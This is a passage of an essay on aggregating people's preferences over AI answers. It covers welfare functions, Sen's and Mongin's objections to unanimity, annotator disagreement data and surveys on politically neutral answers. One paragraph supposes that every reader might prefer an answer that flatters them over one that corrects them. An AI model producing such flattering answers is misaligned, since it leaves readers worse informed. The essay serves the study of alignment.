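John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a rational group must add up its members' utilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, summarise the argument. It concerns *lotteries*, which yield different outcomes with known probabilities. A model that gives answer B 70% of the time and answer C 30% of the time offers its users a lottery. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks lotteries by *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, and that the group does so too. He added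 one version of the Pareto condition: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility has the form

W = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

where *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s utility and *w*ᵢ is a fixed weight. (A constant may be added, but it affects no comparison.)

If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group's value for a lottery can depend only on those expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries offer them, and the group's value is the average of its values for the two. The same holds for any other odds, with the averages weighted by the probabilities. Only a weighted sum of individual expected utilities, possibly plus a constant, has this property.

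The theorem does not specify the weights, and the ranking of answers on the frontier depends on them. If we treat the necklace ratings as utilities and weight the readers equally, B scores 13, C 12 and D 11. C overtakes B if reader 3 has more than twice the weight of reader 2, and D overtakes B if reader 2 has more than three times the weight of reader 1.

We also can't infer the right weights from the readers' choices. If we multiply all of reader 3's utilities by ten, the new utilities describe the same choices between lotteries, but C now has the highest sum. A developer who adds up raw ratings has in effect decided that one point means the same for everybody. That may be reasonable, but it is a moral decision that doesn't follow from the data.

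Maximizing a weighted sum also never selects some compromises. Suppose three answers are worth (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2) to two readers. None dominates another, but no weights select (2, 2), because one of the lopsided answers always has a higher sum. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that a coin toss between the lopsided answers gives each reader an expected 2.5, which both should prefer to a certain 2. That is true before the toss, but one reader still ends up with an answer worth 1.

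People who dislike that result may choose a different welfare function. The *mean* is Harsanyi's sum with equal weights, the *minimum* is the utility of the worst-off reader, and the *product* is all the utilities multiplied together. The first row of the table repeats the earlier comparison of an even answer, worth (2, 2), with an uneven one, worth (3, 1), and also shows the minimum for each. In the other rows, one reader uses the scale differently.

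| Even answer against uneven answer | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) against (3, 1) | 2 against 2: tie | 2 against 1: even | 4 against 3: even |
| Reader 2 adds two to every score: (2, 4) against (3, 3) | 3 against 3: tie | 2 against 3: uneven | 8 against 9: uneven |
| Reader 1 doubles every score: (4, 2) against (6, 1) | 3 against 3.5: uneven | 2 against 1: even | 8 against 6: even |

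Raising the 3 in (3, 1) shows how much inequality each function allows. The uneven answer has the higher mean once reader 1's utility exceeds 3 and the higher product once that utility exceeds 4, but its minimum stays lower however much reader 1 gains.

The lower rows list the assumptions about people behind each function. Ranking answers by the mean gives the same order if a lenient reader adds two points to every score, but it gives more influence to readers who spread their scores widely. Ranking by the product isn't affected by that spread, but it depends on where each reader's zero lies, so it makes most sense when zero has a meaning, such as getting no answer at all. Using the minimum requires that a 2 from one reader represent the same level of satisfaction as a 2 from another.

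When all utilities are positive, only the minimum can fail to score a dominating answer higher. It scores (2, 2) and (2, 5) equally, although the second is better for one person and no worse for the other. The usual fix is to break such ties by the next-lowest utility. Experiments can test which function produces texts that people endorse, and researchers have run some with human groups.

This arithmetic is needed only because people disagree. Arrow thought that nobody could object to following a preference that everyone shares, except perhaps on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want", but several later writers did object.

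### Unanimity against individual rights

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen imagines two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. One is a prude who would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to the other man, whom he considers easily corrupted. The other is lewd and would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy even more the thought of the prude having to read it.

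A liberal would say that each man should decide whether to read the book himself. The prude would choose nobody reading it over reading it himself, while the lewd man would choose reading it himself over nobody reading it. Yet both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it. These three judgments form a cycle, even without majority voting. Sen proved that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, respect unanimity, and give even two people the final say over one pair of options each. The proof doesn't use Arrow's independence condition, so dropping that condition doesn't avoid the result.

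One reply is to disregard preferences about other people's reading. The unanimity then disappears, but only because the rule no longer counts everything people want, which concedes much of Sen's point. Robert Nozick replied that rights remove certain matters from collective choice rather than rank outcomes, and the group ranks whatever is left. On this view the lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse, and they remain free to strike a bargain. Some hoped the conflict would soften if people could describe the same events in different ways, but according to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that it can reappear even then.

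The conflict can arise when a text is about its readers. Suppose an assistant drafts a staff newsletter that has room for one story, which could be about Anna's illness, Ben's illness or neither. Anna wants neither, but would rather have her own story printed than Ben's because she thinks he would regret it. Ben is happy to have his story printed, but would prefer Anna's because he thinks she is too secretive. Both prefer the draft about Anna to the draft about Ben, so a developer who discarded every dominated draft would discard the one about Ben. Yet that is the only draft that respects both people's decisions about their own privacy.

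Most requests involve no such right. Reader 2, for example, has no right to decide the length of an answer that three people share. But annotators may well judge answers by what they think *other* people ought to read, and such a preference resembles the prude's.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Mongin (2015) attacks the Pareto condition more directly in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. People can agree on a choice for conflicting reasons, and Mongin argues that such *spurious unanimity* gives an outsider no reason to endorse the choice. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. One group wants the bridge because they expect it to end the country's traditional way of life. The other group values that way of life and expects the bridge to add a little convenience while leaving it intact. At least one group is wrong about the bridge's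 effects, and if the groups agreed about those effects, they might well disagree about building it.

The duel, where both men overrate their chances, has the same structure. Gilboa and colleagues give each man a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for not fighting and −5 for losing. He prefers to fight if his probability of winning, *p*, satisfies *p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* must be above 5/6, or about 83%. For both men to prefer fighting, their estimates of their own chances must add up to more than 5/3, or about 167%. At even odds, each man's expected utility from fighting is −2.

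Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If people can disagree on them and the Pareto condition applies to every choice, a group generally cannot maximise expected utility except under a form of dictatorship. Gilboa and colleagues therefore narrow the condition to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and that its probabilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities.

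This may be too strict. Suppose a couple ask for advice and both prefer the answer that recommends a fixed-rate mortgage. One expects interest rates to rise and wants the cheaper loan. The other expects rates to fall slightly but wants predictable payments. If both expected a rise, both would still want the fixed rate. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose counting a unanimous preference whenever some shared belief could justify it for everyone. This would count the couple's preference but not the duellists'.

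Even shared beliefs can mislead if people hold different pieces of information. Mongin describes an urn with few white balls, from which two people each draw a ball in private and then put it back. Say 10% of the balls are white and both people draw a white one. Each thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other did the same, so both judge it unlikely that the number of white balls drawn is even. An observer who knows the set-up can work out from their answers that both drew white, so the number is two and their unanimous judgment is wrong.

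Something similar can happen with an answer that cites two medical studies. One reader knows that a journal has retracted the first study, and another knows the same about the second. Each thinks the remaining study is enough, so both prefer this answer to a more cautious one. If they talked, both would change their minds. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the narrower condition can bind a group to a preference like this, which every member would abandon after pooling what they know.

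How much this matters depends on what the readers are judging. If they all prefer B to the vague paragraph because B is clearer, their agreement doesn't rest on a forecast that could be wrong. Advice, predictions and policy arguments are more at risk of false agreement, because readers judge them partly by what they expect to happen. Unlike a bridge, though, a text can supply the missing information. An answer that mentions both retractions may remove the false agreement, and annotators' ratings are more trustworthy after they have seen the evidence than before.

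Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty, where it is harder to accept for texts. Suppose a paragraph contains a joke and a safety warning. Reader 1 values the joke at +3 and the warning at −1, and reader 2 values them the other way round. Both gain 2 from the whole paragraph, although each dislikes the part the other likes. Mongin would say that an outside observer cannot rely on their agreement alone and would have to decide whether jokes and warnings are good. It is fair to ask this of somebody planning a country's future, but including both parts in a paragraph written for these two readers looks like an ordinary compromise.

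In the same paper, Mongin gives a simpler warning that applies more widely. People may prefer what is worse for them, as when a smoker prefers to go on smoking. Similarly, every reader might prefer an answer that flatters them to one that corrects them. The flattering answer would then dominate by the definition used here, even though it could leave every reader worse off.

### Agreement on vague wording

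In the bridge example, everyone knows what the proposal is, but readers of a vague text may not agree on what it says. Suppose two residents rate statements about a city's budget from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Resident 1 | Resident 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The council has not yet decided what to spend on parks. | 3 | 3 |
| Parks should get a fair share of the budget. | 4 | 4 |
| Parks should get 10% of the budget. | 5 | 1 |
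| Parks should get 2% of the budget. | 1 | 5 |

The "fair share" statement dominates the first one and passes an acceptance threshold of 4. But resident 1 takes a fair share to be about 10% and resident 2 about 2%, so they agree on the phrase but not on an amount the council could budget. A statement proposing 6% might also get a 4 from both. That would be a real compromise, but the ratings alone wouldn't distinguish it from the vague statement.

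The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends agreements like this, which he calls *incompletely theorized*. People can endorse freedom of speech in a constitution while disagreeing about which speech it protects, or agree that a particular defendant should win while disagreeing about the theory that explains why. Sunstein is mainly interested in agreement on particular results, which he thinks lets people with deep moral differences live together without giving up their principles. On this view, courts and committees could decide very little if they insisted on shared reasons, as Mongin does.

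The defence works better when people agree on a result than when they agree only on a phrase. If both residents accept 6%, the council can act, whatever their reasons, but if they accept only "a fair share", somebody must still choose a number, and the residents will disagree again. Postponing the choice can be useful, for instance if the council will know more about its revenue next year, but the residents should know that they have agreed to postpone it.

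Vagueness also helps less with some requests than with others. All three readers gave the vague paragraph about necklaces a 3, because they wanted a recommendation and could see they hadn't got one. Vague wording is more likely to win approval in a statement of shared principles, where nobody has to act on the text straight away. A researcher can test whether people agree on more than the wording by replacing the vague phrase with each of its plausible meanings and asking the same people to rate the results. If the residents' 4s turn into a 5 and a 1, the residents disagreed about parks all along.

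## How often annotators disagree about ordinary answers

Most requests to an AI system are more like the necklace question than a city budget, but people still disagree about the answers. For a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Only the combined ratings had been released before. Annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs of answers in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

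### What "diverging" means

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each with four annotators drawn from a pool of 189. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators drawn from a pool of roughly 1,000 American crowdworkers. HelpSteer2's annotators score each answer separately, so the researchers treated a one-point gap between two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

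A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. If four annotators split two against two but all had only a slight preference, the pair didn't count. The other 61% of pairs in MultiPref and 76% in HelpSteer2 therefore include mild conflicts and pairs that everyone called a tie, as well as pairs where one answer dominated the other, so these percentages are upper limits on how often dominance occurred.

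The researchers also counted the pairs in which annotators had significant preferences for opposite answers. These made up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, or a bit over a quarter of MultiPref's diverging pairs and nearly two thirds of HelpSteer2's. The rating method may explain some of this difference, because HelpSteer2 annotators scored each answer and never had to say how much better one was than the other. Scoring one answer 4 and the other 2 was enough to count as a significant preference.

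The meaning of a "significant" preference can also depend on who hires the annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later dataset of over 40,000 pairs from two suppliers. One supplier's annotators mostly called one answer "better", while the other's mostly rated the pair close to a tie. The researchers suspect that the suppliers trained their annotators differently, though the second group may also have had easier requests.

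Another measure of agreement is *weighted kappa*, which is 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The version used here weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two ratings, so "significantly better" against "significantly worse" counts far more than "slightly better" against a tie. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

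Developers often publish much higher agreement figures because they first discard conflicting ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which collected direct comparisons, reports an agreement of 0.489 for the raw data, and Wang and colleagues give 0.878 for the same dataset after filtering. For HelpSteer3, they kept the three most similar ratings of each pair, then removed the pair if those three still differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something. Agreement among the remaining ratings was 0.890.

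This filter can make annotators appear unanimous. Suppose two annotators rate answer X "better" than Y, which counts as 2 points, and a third rates Y slightly better, which counts as −1. The ratings are three points apart, so the filter removes the pair. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that when an annotator's colleagues preferred the same answer and their preferences were at least moderately strong, the annotator sided with them 100% of the time. The paper warns against reading this as universal agreement, and the filter would produce much the same result by itself.

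### How often everyone agrees

Four people with independent tastes who had to choose between two answers would all agree on 12.5% of pairs. But MultiPref's annotators could call a tie, and according to *ResponseRank* (2025) they did so in 26% of their ratings. Four independent people who called ties that often would all prefer the same answer on 3.7% of pairs.

The right-hand column gives estimates of the real share from the bell-curve model of partly shared tastes, not counts from the data. We set the model's correlation ρ to 0.268, because weighted kappa behaves roughly like ρ, and kept the 26% rate of ties.

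| Four annotators, ties allowed | Independent tastes | Estimate for MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| All four prefer the same answer | 4% | 12% |
| One answer dominates the other (includes the row above) | 31% | 49% |
| Annotators prefer different answers | 69% | 51% |

A unanimous share of 12% is three times what chance would produce with this many ties, although it would look random against the usual benchmark. The 51% estimate for conflict is also compatible with the study's 39%, because the study's figure leaves out conflicts between slight preferences.

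*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports the average share of annotators who chose the majority's answer. It was 63% in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in a set of summaries of Reddit posts. These figures should be compared with chance, because even random answers usually produce a majority. If four people chose by tossing coins, the average share would be 69%, more than the 63% in MultiPref. The MultiPref figure probably counts ties against the majority, in which case chance would give about 54%.

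In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators compared the aesthetic quality of two images at a time and agreed unanimously on 42.4% of pairs. If their tastes were independent and there were no ties, they would be expected to agree unanimously on 6.25%. When annotators instead rated single images on a five-level scale, all five gave the same score to only 5.7% of images. People can agree on which of two things is better and still use a rating scale differently.

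Annotators also often disagree without preferring opposite answers. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators who compared research ideas gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons and preferred opposite ideas on only 10%. In the remaining 46%, one person preferred an idea and the other called a tie, so the preferred idea was better for one person and no worse for the other.

### What annotators disagree about

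To find the causes, Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed a list of categories from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, with only moderate agreement (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. The study did not test remedies, and the last column is a separate analysis of what might remove each kind of conflict.

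| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What might remove the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Sometimes a better draft, otherwise a different answer per person |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A different layout per person |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | A different answer per person |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | A question about the user's background |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | A clarifying question |
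| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | Often a better draft |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | Sometimes a better draft, sometimes nothing |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | A better answer |

Errors are the easiest to classify, because nobody wants a false statement. They cause disagreement when some annotators miss them or consider them less serious than others do. Correcting them removes that reason to disagree but may reveal another, such as a difference over how long the answer should be.

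A clarifying question could resolve most disagreements over unclear requests, such as whether an AI asked to pretend to be a database should describe one or behave like one, but it adds an extra turn for the user. An answer that covers every reading avoids the extra turn but is longer, so annotators may disagree about its length instead.

Complexity is similar. One user had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. Both answers described the thought experiment, but one also mentioned the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. Asking how much physics the user knew would help the model choose between them. Asking would help less with an encyclopedia entry, because its readers have varied backgrounds.

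Better drafting can resolve some conflicts over length. An answer about necklaces could open with a one-sentence recommendation and then give the reasons, so a hurried reader could stop early. But an annotator who judges the whole text may still mark it down for length. Format is easier to tailor, since software could show the same comparison of two hot pot styles as a numbered list to one person and under headings to another.

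When annotators disagree because of taste, there may be nothing in the request to clarify. One user asked for a refried bean recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and annotators preferred different poems. People who agree on what a request means can still find different lines funny, though everyone might have preferred a much better poem to either of these.

Refusals shouldn't all be grouped together. The stated reason for refusing was safety in 16% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and none of HelpSteer2's, and the model's own limitations in 4% of each. One user typed "Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals", and one of the answers said the expression was impossible to evaluate. Everyone would presumably prefer the correct answer, 20. When both answers refuse, everyone might also prefer a more tactful refusal.

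The conflict is harder to remove when annotators disagree about whether the model should help at all. In one example, a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer rejected physical discipline while the other offered methods. Giving each annotator the answer they prefer would not satisfy someone who objects to *anyone* receiving those methods, much as Sen's prude objects to the other man reading the book.

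At least 66% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 54% in HelpSteer2 have neither errors nor unclear requests, even if those two problems never occur in the same pair. In these pairs, which make up about 26% of all pairs in MultiPref and 13% in HelpSteer2, the conflict is about style, taste, complexity or refusals. The samples are small, so these shares could easily be off by ten points or more.

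But annotators usually judge answers to somebody else's request. They may disagree about the necklace answer because they imagine different users, when the actual user might have known immediately which answer was better. Their disagreement would then reflect uncertainty about what one person wants, not a conflict between people who must share an answer.

### Separating noise from stable disagreement

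The study attributes most disagreements to individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, because over 75% involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear request. But a sensible reason for a disagreement doesn't prove that the disagreement would last, since the same annotator might choose the shorter answer one day and the longer one another day.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need the same person to judge the same pair twice. We can split a person's preference gap, meaning how much better they find X than Y, into three parts:

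gap = shared judgment + stable personal taste + noise

Two people's gaps are correlated only through the shared part, while one person's gaps on two occasions are also correlated through personal taste. If the three parts are independent and each rating is equally noisy, dividing the correlation between people by the correlation within a person gives the correlation there would be between two people without noise.

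The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied a correlation of about 0.54 between one person's repeated judgments. If the same correlation holds in MultiPref, about 27% of the variation in preference gaps comes from shared judgment, 27% from stable personal taste and 46% from noise. For HelpSteer2, the shares are 39%, 15% and 46%. Without noise, the correlation between two people's judgments would be about 0.50 in MultiPref and 0.72 in HelpSteer2.

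Removing the noise would make unanimity considerably more common, but far from universal. If four people each had to pick one of the two answers, the model predicts that they would all agree on 26% of MultiPref's pairs with the noise and 40% without it. For HelpSteer2, the figures are 33% and 56%.

These numbers are only a rough guide because they come from ten people doing a different task. The ten judged answers to their own past queries, which might have made them more consistent than annotators who judge strangers' requests. But a person who first preferred X and later called a tie was counted as inconsistent, even though they never preferred Y. If real annotators are more consistent than this, a larger share of their disagreement comes from taste rather than noise.

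Results from other repeat tests vary widely. In *InterSocialBench* (2026), people chose what a companion robot should do in various situations. When they saw an item again, they made the same top choice 43 times and a different one 56 times. The paper cautions that one repeated item per person can't separate inattention from real changes in preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on the kind of similarity, and were never off by more than one point. People may be more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them, although the second test was tiny.

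In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold a single choice. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI answers and then had to justify that choice on the next page. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants noticed the swap only 9% of the time. One participant chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the one they had rejected as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

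The experiment is better evidence that people don't monitor these choices closely than that 91% of the preferences had no reason behind them. The page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember what they had read, and some of their justifications matched the original choice even though they reported nothing wrong.

Noise can also come from the task. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes lapses of attention from cases where a person finds several ratings reasonable but may give only one. Someone who likes two answers equally but has to choose one may well choose the other next time, and neither choice is a mistake. Researchers can reduce this problem by allowing ties.

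*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who agreed were more likely to have re-read the answers, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between them at least twice, which the researchers interpret as indecision. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) highlights changes in a rater's state during the work. If people judge differently when tired, for example, their ratings could shift systematically over a session without any lasting difference in taste.

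Models of individual raters can detect stable habits even if no one rates the same item twice, by checking whether a person differs from the others in the same direction across many items. In a labelling case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that such habits explained more of the disagreement than ambiguous items did. The study did not concern preferences between AI answers, so it supports using the method on those preferences more than it supports any particular figure for them.

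Measuring one person's taste requires many judgments, because a ranking based on few votes will look unusual even if the voter's tastes are ordinary. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked AI models separately for each user and compared the results with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates scores after each contest. The two methods produced such different results for the same users that at least one of them must be measuring something besides taste.

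### Evidence from wider populations

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 recruited only fluent English speakers, and HelpSteer2's were all in the United States. PRISM, a 2024 dataset, recruited 1,500 people in 75 countries, who compared answers from 21 models and often discussed values or controversial subjects. But *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40% of PRISM's participants came from the United States or Britain. PRISM also has only one annotator per prompt, so it can't show how often people agree about the same answers.

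Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons for Meta's 2025 Community Alignment dataset from 3,603 people in the same five countries as their YouGov survey. Two thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same set of four answers for 2,582 of the prompts. If ten people chose at random, they would all pick the same answer about once in 262,000 sets, so unanimous choices on even a small share of these prompts would be strong evidence of common taste.

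These choices show only each person's favourite. If one person's favourite is X and another's is Y, neither X nor Y dominates the other. But the choices don't show how either person ranks the two answers they passed over, so they may miss other conflicts, as well as cases where one of those answers dominates the other.

The survey had shaped the design of the dataset. The researchers scored each person's chosen answers on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on individual autonomy. They then scored the answers that 21 models gave to the same requests. The models' English answers were almost all secular and focused on autonomy, and only 41% of people had scores in the range that the models covered. (The other 59% might still find those answers acceptable.)

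Making the models' word choices more random didn't reliably widen the range of values, so two answers sampled in the ordinary way are likely to differ in length, layout or accuracy, but not in moral outlook. That may be one reason style is such a common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their disagreement rates of 39% and 24% don't measure how often people would disagree if the answers expressed different values. Community Alignment has the opposite bias because it asked a model to write answers with diverse values, which created more opportunities for conflict than ordinary use would.

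*PLURAL* extends the coverage to 20 countries. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to turn 2,000 people's responses to an international values survey into about 500,000 invented requests, each with one answer the person should like and one they should dislike. The invented preferences preserve real differences between countries. A simple classifier could use them to identify which of five countries a person came from 78% of the time, compared with 89% using the original survey responses and 20% by chance.

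But none of those 2,000 people saw the AI answers. The dataset records what a model inferred from their values, and each pair contrasts two stances by design. It is a resource for training models to reflect different values, and it can't measure how often real people would disagree about an answer.

### Answers that nobody wrote

These pairwise comparisons only cover answers that already exist. Suppose one annotator prefers a long, correct answer and another prefers a short answer with a mistake. The dataset records a disagreement, but both annotators might prefer a short, correct answer to either of those. Conversely, four annotators may all prefer X to Y even though they would all have preferred a third answer to X.

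To solve this problem, researchers would have to write new answers, preferably in response to the objections, and ask the same people to compare them with the old ones. Having more annotators compare the same pair doesn't solve it.

Pairwise percentages also don't show which answer would make a good compromise, even when that answer is among those compared. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pairwise vote is a tie, and Y is the compromise because everyone ranks it second. If the two halves instead rank them Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y, every vote is still a tie, but X is now the compromise and half the population ranks Y last.

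Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many populations can produce the same pairwise percentages. To find out how many people rank each answer first, researchers need to ask people for their favourites or full rankings from larger sets of answers.

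## Surveys and public votes on contested questions

In 2025, OpenAI collected full rankings of AI answers to questions where people's values differ (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About 1,000 participants in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each prompt. A model wrote three of the answers to reflect different opinions about the ideal response, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the other.

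The first prompt in the published data asks whether people should stop eating beef. Answer A lists environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations and calls the decision personal. B defends everyone's freedom to eat what they like. C defends beef as part of many cultures' heritage, and D argues that eating it is immoral. Fourteen people ranked the answers twice, first by their own preference and then by what would be best for the world.

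| Comparison | Own preference | Best for the world |
|---|---|---|
| A against D | 13 to 1 | 14 to 0 |
| C against D | 10 to 0, with 4 ties | 10 to 1, with 3 ties |
| A against B | 7 to 6, with 1 tie | 8 to 3, with 3 ties |

By people's own preferences, C dominates D, because ten people prefer C and nobody prefers D. A falls short of dominating D only because one person ranked A last. These results swap when the same people think about the world. Everyone then ranks A above D, but C no longer dominates D, because one person ranks D above C. If coin tosses decided each person's preference, A would beat D unanimously about once in 8,000 comparisons of the two answers.

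D is easier to beat than most answers because it takes an extreme position and nine of the fourteen people called it unacceptable. A and B are the popular answers, and people's own preferences between them split almost evenly, as the spatial model would predict. Only one person called A or B unacceptable, and that person rejected all four answers with the comment "we all deserve good things". One prompt can't show how common any of this is, but it shows how a single odd rating can prevent universal acceptance.

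### Agreement with a rulebook and agreement with each other

OpenAI mainly wanted to compare these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

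The 80% figure doesn't measure how often participants agreed with each other. If it refers to choices between two answers, and nobody calls a tie, two people can disagree only when exactly one of them departs from the model's ranking. Each departs from it 20% of the time, so they agree at least 60% of the time. If their departures are independent, they agree 68% of the time, and five people are unanimous 33% of the time. If all five always depart together, they are unanimous every time, and the 20% consists of cases where the whole crowd disagrees with the Spec. A gap on sexual content could therefore mean that people are divided, or that most of them want something the Spec forbids.

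The 80% figure also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the Spec. OpenAI points out that a principle such as fulfilling requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" can be read in several ways, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced which reading the model used. That training could have brought the model's rankings closer to the participants' than the Spec's text alone would have.

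*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) examined why participants ranked AI answers as they did. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. The cleaned dataset has 986 prompts with an average of 15.4 criteria each. Some criteria are incompatible. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include Islamic context. The researchers call some of these differences irreconcilable, such as whether to take a stance or stay balanced, and whether to refuse or engage.

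They also made a shorter version that keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. The researchers selected criteria by their *average* rating, so a criterion can be included even if a minority strongly objects to it. About 95% of prompts kept all four criteria, but for this reason the figure is weak evidence of common ground. In one prompt, for example, a user asks for help talking to their child "about our beliefs on being gay". Under the shortened list, the answer should keep a neutral tone without personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would be unlikely to consider that affirmation neutral.

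A follow-up with 982 people found that it is easier to satisfy a crowd than each of its members. Participants ranked three versions of an answer, and the researchers scored each version by the criteria it met. When two versions were compared, the scores agreed with the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time but predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60%. Part of that difference is unavoidable because people disagree. If 60% of people prefer one version, a score that favours it matches the crowd but is wrong for the other 40%.

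### What Democrats and Republicans think of neutral answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied how American partisans see AI answers about politics. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to the public without naming the models (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people.

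Respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in models from seven. On the death penalty, the answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba contained only arguments for abolition and no mention of victims' families or deterrence. The answer from a Google model that the researchers had instructed to be neutral included strong arguments on both sides and the fact that American states remain divided.

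Harrison reports that people found the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to trust them and to consider using the model. These results combine all respondents, so they don't show whether the neutral answer is better for both parties. According to the Polarization Research Lab, the instruction reduced perceived bias "particularly among Republicans", and it was Republicans who reported modestly more interest in using the models in future. The findings are consistent with both parties preferring the neutral answer, but also with Republicans preferring it and Democrats finding it about as good as the original.

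Perceived slant is also a poor measure of preference. A Democrat can recognise that an answer leans left and still prefer it, so agreement between the parties about which way it leans doesn't show that both want it changed.

The researchers repeated the survey with models released by late summer 2025, and Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* breaks down the quality ratings by party. Each party rated answers slanted towards its own side higher than the other party did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher ratings to answers that respondents had judged unslanted. In Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), Hall makes the stronger claim that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party.

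This is closer to group-average dominance, but the comparison sorts answers by how slanted they seemed to readers, and readers may call an answer unslanted because they like it. Clear, well-written answers could then end up in the unslanted category whatever their politics. The experiment with the neutral instruction avoids this problem because the researchers decided which answers were meant to be neutral before anyone rated them.

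Neutral answers appear to be popular, but developers have been slow to supply them. Schaul put the study's questions to newer models for the Washington Post in June 2026. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini offered both sides in more than 90%. However, the test limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for two arguments, and Anthropic objected that its model Claude normally has more space for context. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the results.

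Neutrality can also conflict with accuracy. In a 2024 example from Hall's essay, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide. The 30 survey topics mostly concern values, where people can agree on the facts and still want different policies. The popularity of balanced answers on those topics is no reason to expect people to want balance where the evidence is one-sided.

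### Approval from both sides of an issue

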